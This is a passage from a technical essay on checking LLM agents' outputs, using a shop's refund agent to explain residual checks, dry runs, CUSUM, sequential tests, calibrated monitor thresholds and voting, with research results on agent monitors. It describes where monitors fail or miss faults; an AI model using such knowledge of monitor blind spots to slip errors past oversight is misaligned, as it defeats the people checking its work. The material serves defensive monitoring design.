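The method doesn't check its inputs. If the database returns $56 as the lamp's price, the model and the gate both calculate $56 and the residual is zero. The method also checks only the arithmetic that follows the model's choices. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes data analyses that run without error but answer the wrong question because the agent picked the wrong source, scope or statistical definition. The paper's system makes the agent declare those choices and compares proposed operations with what the agent has observed in the files. In the refund record, the corresponding choice is the quantity. If the model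 misreads the email as a complaint about two lamps, it outputs a quantity of two and an amount of $80, and the recalculation also gives $80.

### Conservation rules and database constraints

Chemical engineers check flow meters using the rule that the mass entering a pipe junction must equal the mass leaving it. Similarly, the shop can check that the price of the items on an order plus delivery equals the amount charged to the card. With the false $56 price, two lamps and delivery come to $118, but the payment service recorded a charge of $86. The $32 residual shows the error that recalculation missed. This works because the payment service keeps its own record. The gate can run the check as soon as the price arrives, which fits Kraishan's advice to validate values when they enter the agent's context.

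Other rules are inequalities. For example, refunds on an order can't exceed what the customer paid, and a customer who bought two lamps can't return three. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) implements such rules as small Python functions that examine a tool call's arguments and the database before a write. Blocking bad writes improved both safety and task success, because each bad write would have silently corrupted the records and made the task impossible to finish.

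Dip and colleagues use extra queries to test a conservation rule for counts, which is that the counts for the parts must add up to the count for the whole. Suppose a catalogue holds 100 blood samples, 30 of them from smokers. The counts for smokers and non-smokers should add up to 100. An interface that ignores the smoking condition returns 100 for each group, so the sum is 200 and the check fails. Their system, SilentGuard, runs these queries itself and withholds any count that fails. Across the seven open models, wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three commercial models they also tested, wrong answers fell from 89.4% to zero.

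However, SilentGuard rarely found the right count in the faulty runs, and 95.8% of them ended with the answer that the count could not be determined. The code had to withhold the number. When it only warned the agent that the check had failed, 70.1% of answers were still wrong, because the open models usually reported the number anyway.

The 1.7% also applies only to the kinds of fault the rule was meant to catch. After freezing the method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new fault types and tested the checks without a model in the loop. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%. In one of the new types, the catalogue matched word stems instead of whole words. Its counts were wrong but still added up, so the check did not trigger in any of the 36 tasks, and 32 wrong answers went through.

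### Rehearsing the action

A dry run carries out an action where it can be undone and compares its effects with the request. The idea is familiar in control engineering. For example, the plant-recovery system in *From Detection to Action* simulates each proposed corrective action under the current fault and applies rule-based checks to the result. Dry runs are easy in a database because a program can make the changes inside a transaction, list them, and then commit them or roll them back.

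Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a system, EffectMatch, in *Beyond Approved Actions*. In their main example, an application approves changing an invoice from pending to paid. The update succeeds, but an automatic rule in the database also inserts a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch finds two changes where the approval lists one, and rolls both back. On 12 business tasks, it rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and injected fault, and accepted every fault-free run.

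The approved list came from the task request, the initial records and the business rules. The researchers insist on keeping it separate from the agent's call, because if the agent wrote the list from that call, the comparison would be "self-attestation". A shop would make this mistake if it rehearsed an $80 refund and then checked that the ledger had changed by $80.

Rehearsal is especially useful for computer commands, whose text may reveal little about their effects. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same command to clean and rebuild a project deletes temporary files in one folder and the source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a short report of the effects to a second LLM, which compares them with the user's task. With Caper, harm occurred in 6.7% of 682 tasks, compared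 with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. In another test, the researchers hid the harm inside a tool that the command called, and the rate was 7.8% with Caper and at least 35.3% with the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

Asking a model to predict an action's effects is a weaker substitute for observing them. Wu and colleagues found that predicted effects reduced harm but not the blocking of safe commands, while observed effects reduced both. *SafePred* (2026) reports that predictions made computer-using agents safer, but concludes from an analysis of failures that such guardrails are limited by the quality of their reasoning and of the written safety policy. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more heavily on predictions did not steadily improve safety, could reduce task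 completion and cost substantially more. This is not very surprising, because a predicted effect is itself a model output with its own fault term.

A rehearsal can't include effects that leave the sandbox. Caper disables outside network access because a rollback can't retrieve data that has already been sent. The shop can likewise rehearse the entry in its ledger but not the transfer to the customer's bank.

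The rehearsal can also go out of date. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, study changes that occur between a check and the action it approved. At the shop, an employee might refund the same lamp by hand while the agent's request waits at the gate. It is better to check the refundable balance again at the moment of payment than to block every request whose records have changed. Blocking them all would also prevent a double payment, but it would stop requests after harmless changes, such as a new note on the order.

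### Changing the input and comparing the answers

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a system's outputs should change, or stay the same, when its inputs change. A tester can use one to find an error without having the right answer. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) uses these relations to detect false statements by LLMs.

The shop refunds the price of a damaged item, so the delivery fee should not affect the refund. The gate can copy the order record, change the fee from $6 to $9 and run the model again. If the model wrongly added the fee, its answer goes from $46 to $49. If it returned the order total, the answer goes from $86 to $89. Either change is a nonzero residual. A model that refunds both lamps will return $80 each time, so the test misses that error. The test also requires a second model call, and an answer that varies by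 chance can cause a false alarm.

The strongest recent figures are for catalogue interfaces, where the test changes a filter's value and checks whether the count changes too. On real public services, Dip and colleagues used it to catch 26 of 28 ignored filters. In a harder case, the documentation for a wildlife database gave the wrong date format, and agents' answers were wrong 97.1% of the time. The test reduced this to 20.0%, mostly by withholding the answer. Language models would probably be harder to test, because fewer exact rules govern how their answers should change when the input changes.

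### Tracing claims, repeating the question and looking inside the model

These last three references require less knowledge of the task, and they say correspondingly less about whether the answer is right.

**Tracing** connects each claim in an output to a source document. In Dubey's version, every sum of money that an agent states must appear in a tool result or follow from such results by arithmetic. The check raised no false alarms in 25 healthy runs. When Dubey provoked agents into inventing inputs, the check caught six of 11 cases. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) covers a wider range of errors, including outdated and contradictory answers. The system with a verification step never returned a plausible wrong answer, while those without one did so in 13.2% to 17.6% of cases. The tests used a fixed set of templates, and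 the paper warns against treating the result as a general guarantee.

Tracing works best against invention. It is much less use for refunds, because $40, $46, $80 and $86 all follow from the order record.

**Repeating the question** gives the three-reading residual from a single model, but it catches only errors that come and go. Dip and colleagues tested a similar method that sends every tool call twice. On one set of tasks where the fault affected only the first call, it raised task success to 60.4%, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. When the fault persisted, 74.4% of answers were wrong, about the same as with no check. The method also repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run, so a shop should repeat only the reading, never the payment.

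Signals from inside the model include the probabilities it assigns to its words and the activity of its artificial neurons. A probe, a small program trained on that activity, can learn patterns that tend to precede errors. Dubey accepts that probes do better than outside observation when the developer has access to the model's weights, and cites work in which probes predicted an agent's failure from its first round. Dubey's own monitor ranked failures just as well without word probabilities on four sets of runs.

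A shop that rents its model from a provider may not have access to the model's neurons. Even if it does, a probe measures whether the model's activity resembles its activity during past errors, which is only indirectly related to the amount owed. If the model receives a false price of $56 from the database and uses it, its activity may look normal, so the probe may miss the error.

### Faults that leave every residual at zero

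The three readings of $80 show why some faults are undetectable. Each has a fault of $40, so f = 40C and Wf = 40WC = 0. The condition WC = 0, which cancels the unknown amount, also cancels this fault. No other choice of W would help, because every valid W satisfies that condition.

*Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis* (Nyberg, 1997) proves that, in linear systems, whether a fault is detectable depends on the system and its sensors rather than on a particular check. If no residual responds to a fault, the engineer has to add a measurement or a relation.

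Nyberg also distinguishes between faults that keep a residual away from zero and faults that disturb it only briefly. Suppose the tank's thermometer suddenly starts reading six degrees high. A check on how fast the temperature changes will respond to the jump, but after that the readings rise and fall at a normal rate and the residual returns to zero, although every reading is still wrong. A shop that compares each week's average refund with the previous week's would have the same problem if a policy change left its prompt outdated. The comparison might show one odd week, but after that it would be comparing wrong refunds with wrong refunds.

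The next table applies four of the checks to the refund agent. Recalculation uses the quantity in the model's record. Under the balance rules, the order must match the card charge, and the refund must not exceed that charge.

| Faulty output | Recalculation | Balance rules | Changed delivery fee | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $46, delivery fee added | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| $86, order total for one lamp | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
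| $400, misplaced decimal point | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| $56, false price in the database | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| $80, two lamps instead of one | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| $40 on another customer's order | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

In the last row, the model has output order 10483 instead of 10482. Order 10483 belongs to a different customer who also bought a $40 lamp. The order exists, the amount matches the price, the card charge adds up and the refund is within the limit. All four checks pass, so the shop refunds the wrong customer. None of the checks uses the identity of the person who wrote the email, so none can detect that the order belongs to someone else.

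The shop can catch most wrong order numbers by having the gate require the email address on the order to match the sender's address. The gate must take the sender's address from the message itself, not from the model's record. This check will also hold up customers who write from a second address, and two customers who share an office address could still get each other's refunds.

The output format can also help. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) compared ways for an LLM to specify an edit to a program. When the model gave a line number and the file had shifted by one line, the edit corrupted 99.1% of files. When the model had to quote the text it was replacing, a mismatch usually stopped the edit. An order number resembles a line number because a slightly wrong one may still be valid. If the model also has to return the customer's name and the order date, the gate can compare all three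 with the database, and a wrong number is much less likely to pass.

The wrong quantity is harder to detect, because no database records how many lamps broke. The shop needs another measurement, perhaps a form on which the customer ticks the damaged items.

### If code can recompute the answer, why use a model?

For the refund amount, this objection is right. The shop should remove the amount from the model's record and have ordinary code multiply price by quantity. That prevents the $46, $86 and $400 errors instead of catching them. The model still has to identify the order, item, quantity and reason from the customer's email, and code can't compute those from the price list.

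Checking that smaller record often takes much less work than producing it. Code can't easily extract an order number from a rambling complaint, but it can confirm in milliseconds that the order exists and contains a lamp. Similarly, in the block-stacking puzzles that Samani and Atkeson used, a short program can test a plan that would take far more work to find. Althoubi's study used 9,930 computer commands for 482 tools. A program that only inspected each command before it ran caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Its simplest tests, which checked whether a command's syntax was correct and its program existed, caught half of all the errors without a false alarm.

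These checks take little work partly because they test less than the whole answer. A command can be valid and still delete the wrong folder, and an order can exist but belong to somebody else. A check that covers the meaning of a request may take as much work as the original task. Someone has to read the email again, or have a model read it, to confirm that "mine arrived cracked, though my sister's is fine" refers to one lamp. If an employee does this for every request, the shop gains little from using the model. A second model could do it instead, but its reading is also fallible, and the shop has to decide how much disagreement between the two should stop a payment.

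## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring how well the check works

Suppose the second model reads the customer's email and scores the first model's refund record from 0 to 1, with higher scores for records that look correct. The gate holds any payment whose score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold stops more wrong payments, but it also stops more correct ones. If the scores of correct and incorrect records overlap, any threshold will hold some correct payments or release some wrong ones.

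Engineers describe the check's performance with two rates. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the check flags, and the missed detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that it lets through.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refunds and 1% of the records are faulty. The check catches 90% of faulty records and has a 5% false alarm rate. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 faulty records and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real.

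In general, if p is the share of outputs that are faulty, d the share of faults that the check catches and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on p, the base rate of faults. If a developer tests the same check on a collection in which half the records are faulty, 95% of its alarms will be real. The share would be much lower in the shop, where faults are rare.

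A developer can't infer the false alarm rate from the score either, even if the score is an accurate probability that the output is correct. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example in which 99% of outputs score 0.005 and the other 1% score 0.5. The scores are perfectly calibrated, so 0.5% of the outputs in the first group are correct, and half of those in the second. A developer who wants at most 1% false alarms might flag every output that scores 0.01 or less. But this would flag about half of all correct outputs, because the low-scoring group is so large that it contains about as many correct outputs as the other group. The developer can only find the false alarm rate by running the check on outputs known to be correct and counting how many it flags.

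### Deriving the threshold from costs

A false alarm usually costs less than a wrong payment, so the shop can accept several of one to prevent one of the other. Let W be the cost of a wrong payment, H the cost of a needless hold, and q the chance that a particular payment is wrong. Releasing the payment costs qW on average, and holding it costs (1 − q)H. Holding is cheaper when

q > H / (W + H)

If a wrong payment costs $40 and a needless hold costs $2 of an employee's time, the gate should hold any payment with more than a 4.8% chance of being wrong.

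The gate can use this rule directly only if it has a probability, and a model's raw score often isn't one. The shop can instead try several thresholds on past refunds that employees have checked, and add up the costs for each. The table shows this with invented figures for the 10,000 refunds. The medium threshold is the check described above.

| Threshold | Faults caught | Needless holds | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost |
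|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | – | $4,000 |
| Low | 60 | 50 | 55% | $1,700 |
| Medium | 90 | 495 | 15% | $1,390 |
| High | 97 | 1,980 | 5% | $4,080 |

The medium threshold is the cheapest, although 85% of its alarms are false. The high threshold catches the most faults but costs more than having no check. Moving from medium to high stops seven more wrong payments, worth $280, at a cost of $2,970 in extra holds.

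The best threshold also depends on the size of the payment. For a $400 refund, the rule gives a limit of 0.5%, so the gate should hold it on quite weak evidence. For a $5 refund, the limit is 29%, and paying it is usually cheaper than holding it. Other costs are harder to price, such as losing a customer who receives $36 too little. The calculation also assumes that employees correct every wrong payment the gate holds, and that nobody writes emails to keep the gate from holding a payment.

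### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

None of the checks on a single record could detect that the model had refunded two lamps instead of one, but a check on a series of records might. If the model starts to misread quantities more often after the provider updates it, a larger share of refunds will cover every item on the order. A high share on one day could be due to chance, but a high share on several days in a row probably isn't.

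The standard tool for this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection. Each day, the shop's code calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which that day's share exceeds its usual level. It then updates a running total S:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The total, S, starts at zero. The code subtracts the allowance k each time so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. It also keeps S from going below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't hide a later fault. The code raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. In the example below, k is 0.5, h is 3.5, and the provider changes the model on day 5.

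| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

The alarm goes off on day 8. No single day reached two standard deviations, so a daily threshold at that level would have missed the change. By then the shop has paid four days of wrong refunds, but it can prevent a fifth day of them.

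A higher h means fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a reasoning model has settled on an answer, gives the classical formula for setting h. If each step adds the logarithm of how much more likely the observation is after the change than before it, setting h to the natural logarithm of γ makes the average wait for a false alarm at least γ steps. For an average of at least 1,000 steps, h would be about 6.9. The classical theory assumes that observations are independent, but successive steps of an agent seldom are.

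*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measured how much accumulating evidence across tokens helps to detect the point in a text where a model starts making things up. A CUSUM with a learned score detected this point within 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a method that judged each token separately at the same false alarm rate. Both figures count only the cases that the detector caught. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens.

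CUSUM updates with each observation, regardless of how much time has passed since the last one. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) warns about monitors that instead discount past evidence at a fixed rate over time. The interval between an agent's actions can vary by orders of magnitude across deployments, so a rate that suits one agent may erase all the evidence between two steps of a slower one.

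### A sequential test with a bound on false alarms

A CUSUM that runs long enough will raise a false alarm. That is acceptable when monitoring a shop all year, but a developer may want to limit false alarms within a single agent run, for example by interrupting at most 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. Testing each step separately at the 5% level doesn't achieve this, because the chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps would be about 40%.

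E-valuator, the method that Sadhuka and colleagues published in December 2025, uses a sequential likelihood-ratio test instead. After each step of a run, a second model called a verifier scores the work so far. The test compares how probable the whole series of scores would be in a failing run and in a successful one:

M_t = P(scores so far, if the run will fail) / P(scores so far, if it will succeed)

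The alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α, where α is the largest false alarm rate that the developer will accept. If α is 0.05, M has to reach 20. If every score is twice as likely in a failing run as in a successful one, M goes 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, and the alarm goes off at step five.

The bound holds because, in a successful run, M behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose a low score occurs in 40% of steps in failing runs and 20% of steps in successful ones, and that steps are independent. A low score multiplies M by 0.4/0.2, or 2, and a high score multiplies it by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20, however long the game lasts. This is Ville's inequality. Because of it, the developer can check after every step and stop at any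 time without the chance of a false alarm exceeding α.

The guarantee applies only if the ratios are exact, and nobody knows the true probabilities. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate them by training a simple classifier for each step on labelled runs, and they found a few hundred runs sufficient. They recommend a second way to set the threshold, which allows for errors in the estimates. They record the highest M in each of a set of successful runs that the classifiers have not seen, then set the threshold high enough that, with a chosen level of confidence, at most a share α of successful runs will ever exceed it.

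They tested both versions on questions in mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, and on chess games. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, they reported these results for an α of 0.5:

| Method | Failing runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, recalibrated | 84% | 61% |
| E-valuator, 1/α threshold | 62% | 21% |
| E-valuator, calibrated threshold | 81% | 48% |

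Only the first method exceeded the limit. An α of 0.5 is far too lenient for payments, though, because it allows the gate to hold half of all correct refunds. The 1/α threshold can also flag far fewer successful runs than α allows when runs are short. On medical questions, which took the agent 2.4 steps on average, it flagged only 4.5% of successful runs at α = 0.5. In long chess games, it exceeded its limit at low values of α, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated ratios.

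A follow-up, *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), keeps the 1/α alarm but replaces the verifier with human-readable rules, such as combinations of repeated failed actions and tool errors. The researchers used 180 runs of a small coding agent to learn the rules and 120 to test them. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, and saved 34% of the tokens. Its α was 0.01, but the full guarantee adds a separate 10% allowance, set during training, for successful runs on which the learned rules trigger too often. With only 22 successful runs, the measured false alarm rate of 13.6% has a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 35%.

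The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate here too. Of the 32 runs that the monitor stopped, 29 were really failing, a high share because this agent failed most of its tasks. If a check with the same two rates were used on the shop's refunds, 1% of which are faulty, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

### A simpler calibrated threshold

E-valuator needs a trained classifier for every step. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, asked whether that was necessary. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score drops below a single fixed threshold. To choose the threshold, they take n successful runs and select the highest value for which

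(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false alarm rate that the developer will accept. With 99 successful runs and an ε of 5%, the threshold may produce at most four false alarms. The added 1 is a margin for the limited sample. This keeps the false alarm rate within ε on average over possible calibration samples, and a stricter version keeps it there with a chosen level of confidence.

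They compared both versions with E-valuator on mathematics problems and on harmful conversations, using the same verifier scores for every method. All the monitors kept within their limits except E-valuator with the 1/α threshold, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on answers from Mistral-7B, a small older model. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the research, gives approximate results for a 20% limit. "Alarm point" is the average share of the output the model had produced when the alarm came.

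| Outputs monitored | Simple threshold: caught | Simple threshold: alarm point | E-valuator: caught | E-valuator: alarm point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 35% | 80% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 40% | 76% | 49% |
| Harmful text, FineHarm | 99.5% | 14% | 99.5% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations, Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 26% | 54% | 55% |

The simple threshold did about as well as E-valuator in three of the four settings. In the fourth, it caught far fewer harmful conversations. Its alarms came earlier there on average, but each method's average includes only the cases it caught, and a method that catches only the obvious cases will tend to have an earlier average.

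The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the probabilities that Mistral-7B had assigned to its own words, detection fell from over 90% to around 50% at a false alarm limit of 30%. Detection fell for all four monitors. A team with a limited budget should probably improve the score before paying for a more elaborate test.

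Another advantage of the simple method for payments is that a developer can use it to limit missed faults instead of false alarms. E-valuator does not guarantee a limit on missed faults. Calibrating for missed faults requires faulty examples, which are scarce. To limit missed faults to 5%, the same formula requires at least 19. If 1% of refunds are faulty, employees would have to check about 1,900 refunds to find 19 faulty ones, and the threshold would have to catch them all. Limiting missed faults also increases false alarms, particularly when the model is usually right. In the mathematics tests, this increase was larger for Claude than for Mistral.

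Both methods assume that future runs resemble the ones used for calibration. A study that moved a monitor from one model to another shows more clearly how much this assumption matters.

### Dubey's monitor and its limits

Dubey's study covers residuals, CUSUM, recalibration, exact checks and repair, which is more of this section's subject than any other study covers. It uses 2,823 agent runs from three agent frameworks, with three small open models and one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

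Dubey records three groups of measurements at each step: the content of the agent's text, how uncertain the model was about its words, and facts about the action, such as which tool the agent called and how long it took. A small neural network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the next step's measurements. The prediction error is the residual, and a separate CUSUM accumulates it for each group. The alarm uses the highest of the three totals, so a fault that affects only one group isn't diluted by the other two. Dubey sets the threshold from healthy runs not used for training. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds, far less time than asking a second LLM.

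The monitor did best on faults that changed the agent's behaviour. Across nine sets of runs, it caught between 48% and 100% of cases where the agent got stuck in a loop. It caught at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document, because an agent can process the wrong document normally. Dubey later added measurements of how well a tool's result matched the request, which raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% in a pooled test.

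Accumulation also helps more when the run continues for longer after a fault begins. Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler one that has no memory. The monitor with memory caught 40 percentage points more failures when the run lasted at least nine steps after the fault began, and nine points more when three steps or fewer remained. A refund agent that reads an email, looks up an order and outputs an amount would have too few steps to get the larger advantage.

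#### Moving the monitor to another model

Dubey measured how well the monitor separated failing runs from healthy ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor calibrated on Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.527 when Dubey moved it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and injected faults. It also flagged 75% of the healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised its AUROC to 0.885.

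The method therefore worked on the second model, but the calibration didn't carry over. The shop's threshold is likewise valid for only one combination of model, prompt and tools. If the provider replaces the model unannounced, the gate may start holding most correct refunds, or the missed detection rate may rise unnoticed.

#### The monitor against exact checks

Dubey ran the monitor and the exact checks on the same runs. Recalculating the agent's total from its tool results caught 60% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 correct runs. Adding the second exact check, for missing tool calls, raised detection to the 96% given earlier. The monitor caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 11 of the 63 correct runs (17%). In the later test on fresh runs, recalculation alone caught 54%, again with no false alarms.

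The two approaches caught similar shares of failures, but only the monitor raised false alarms. The exact checks also needed no calibration. They caught all 110 failures by the Llama model and flagged none of its correct runs, although there were only ten. There is little reason to rely on a statistical monitor where code can recompute an answer.

Dubey also tested an LLM as a judge of whole runs. An earlier part of the analysis had assumed that such a judge would catch 90% of failures and flag 2% of healthy runs. On 161 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy runs. The judge and the monitor had different weaknesses, however. The judge caught every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted content, while the monitor caught all the corrupted-content cases on the same runs.

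#### Injected and natural failures

Dubey deliberately caused, or injected, most of the failures in the study. To see whether the results applied to natural failures, Dubey also ran 30 tasks without injecting any. These runs used a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random. Eleven of them failed. In seven, the agent stopped without an answer. In three it made up a figure, and in one it blended information that its sources didn't support.

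The monitor caught one of the three invented figures. Its AUROC on the natural failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, which is worse than chance. Even after Dubey recalibrated it on healthy runs at the same temperature, it flagged 36% of healthy runs. A five-line check for an empty or unfinished final step caught all seven silent stops with no false alarms.

Eleven failures are too few for a firm conclusion, so Dubey tried to collect more in a second study, with the analysis fixed in advance. That study needed at least ten invented answers but produced only two in 55 runs, so Dubey made no claim about detection from it. The evidence that injected failures are a poor stand-in for natural ones is therefore thin but consistent, and it is a reason for caution about other results that rest on injected faults, including Kraishan's.

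#### Rolling back and trying again

Detecting a fault is useful only if something is done about it. Dubey tested the rollback described earlier on 55 runs that the exact checks had correctly flagged as wrong. Some reruns succeed by luck, so the control was a rerun with no new information. The other reruns each added something to the prompt.

| What the rerun added | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
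| Nothing (control) | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The error found, with figures | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, without figures | 45% |

Only the last method's result remained statistically significant after Dubey corrected for testing five methods against one control. Over all 120 runs, that method raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and broke no correct runs, because the checks had flagged none of them.

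Messages with figures led to no better recovery than messages that gave the agent only the name of the check, even though nearly half of those with figures contained the correct total. Reruns also failed when the fault was outside the model. For example, a broken tool returned the same bad result on the second attempt.

All of this evidence comes from one author, who mostly tested small models on simple tasks. Some of the key comparisons use only a few dozen runs, and nobody else appears to have repeated them. The difference between 45% and 36% recovery could easily be due to chance, although the large gap in false alarms between the exact checks and the monitor is unlikely to be.

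### Testing a check by injecting faults

A shop can measure its missed detection rate by putting known faults into a test copy of the system and counting how many the check misses. It can't measure the rate from ordinary records, because a wrong refund that nobody noticed looks just like a correct one.

Madhava Gaikwad has proposed a vocabulary and a procedure for such tests, without pass marks, in two Internet-Drafts, *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) and *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026). Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards, and anyone can submit one. These two are an individual's proposal, dated August 2026, and they expire in February 2027.

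The drafts are about monitors for a whole service, such as one that tracks how often a model refuses requests. The CUSUM on refund quantities also monitors a whole service, so the table uses it as the example.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection latency | Time from the start of the fault to the alarm | Three days, from day 5 to day 8 |
| Detection coverage | Share of injected faults that raise an alarm | 17 of 20 |
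| Detection threshold magnitude | Smallest fault that the monitor detects with a stated coverage | Wrong quantities in 4% more refunds |
| False detection rate | Alarms per unit of time when there is no fault | One in 200 days |
| Boundary masking | Share of the fault that other components remove before the monitor can observe it | 0.8, if a filter corrects four in five wrong quantities |

These figures are hard to interpret separately. A monitor that raises an alarm for one fault in ten may still have a short average latency, because the average leaves out the nine faults it missed. Lowering the threshold also shortens the latency, but it causes more false alarms. Gaikwad therefore requires testers to publish latency with the false detection rate, and coverage with the size of the fault.

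The tester first records how much the measured quantity varies when nothing is wrong, since nobody can expect a monitor to detect a fault smaller than that variation. The tester then fixes the monitor's settings and decides what will count as an alarm before starting the trials. In each trial, the tester introduces one fault at a recorded time, waits for an alarm or a time limit, removes the fault and lets the monitor settle. Each combination of fault type, size, pattern (sudden, gradual or intermittent) and traffic level needs at least 20 trials. Traffic matters because the monitor gathers evidence from each request, so it will take longer to detect a fault in a quiet week.

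The tester finds the smallest detectable fault by binary search. If the monitor reliably detects the fault when 8% of refunds have wrong quantities but not when 2% do, the next trials use 5%. The tester keeps halving the gap between the detected and undetected rates until it is small enough.

The action gate needs a simpler test because it judges each payment separately. The shop could take several hundred refund records that employees have confirmed as correct and make copies with one fault in each, working through the fault table. For example, one copy could have the delivery fee added, another the wrong quantity, and another a neighbouring order number. A test gate with no connection to the payment service then checks both sets. The false alarm rate is the share of originals it flags, and the missed detection rate is the share of faulty copies it lets through. The shop should report the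 missed detection rate separately for each fault, because an average would depend mainly on how many easy faults the tester had included.

Because natural failures can look quite different from injected ones, the shop should also have employees check a random sample of the payments the gate released.

### What zero false alarms can prove

Dubey's exact checks raised no false alarms in 63 correct runs. That doesn't make their false alarm rate zero. If the true rate is f and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 63 runs is (1 − f)^63. The largest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

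(1 − f)^63 = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/63) ≈ 0.046

So the true rate could be as high as about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation, which is 4.8% here. The exact calculation also applies to missed faults, so a check that catches all 20 injected faults could still miss up to 14% of faults in the long run.

| Trials without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
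|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 63 | 4.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,825 | 0.16% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

The row for 1,825 healthy runs is also from Dubey's study. A check on whether each tool result had a valid form flagged none of them, which is much stronger evidence of a low false alarm rate than 0 in 63.

By the same arithmetic, a developer needs at least 59 successful runs to calibrate E-valuator's threshold so that it guarantees at most 5% false alarms with 95% confidence. With fewer runs, the method sets the threshold to infinity, so the alarm never sounds.

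When faults are rare, the difference between a false alarm rate of 4.6% and one of zero is large. Suppose a check catches 60 of the 100 faulty records in the shop's 10,000 refunds. With a false alarm rate of 4.6%, it would also flag about 460 correct refunds, and only 12% of its alarms would be real. At 0.1%, it would flag about ten correct refunds, and 86% of its alarms would be real. A test on 63 correct runs is too small to distinguish these two rates. To establish the lower rate, employees would have to confirm that about 3,000 refunds were correct and find that the check had flagged none of them.

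## Asking several models and voting

The exact checks could not detect that the model had refunded two lamps instead of one, because only the customer's email shows how many arrived broken. The shop can have more than one model read that email. In the standard arrangement, which engineers call triple modular redundancy, three copies of a component do the same job and a simple voter takes the answer that at least two of them give.

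### The probability that a vote fails

Suppose each of three models gets a refund wrong with probability p, and an error by one makes errors by the others no more likely. The vote can go wrong only if at least two models are wrong. There are three possible pairs, each with probability p²(1 − p) of being the only two wrong models, and all three are wrong with probability p³:

P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

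If p is 0.05, the result is 0.0075 − 0.00025 = 0.00725, so the error rate falls from one in 20 to about one in 138. This slightly overstates the error rate for refunds, because two wrong models may return different amounts. If one model returns $46, another $80 and the third the correct $40, there is no majority and the gate can hold the payment.

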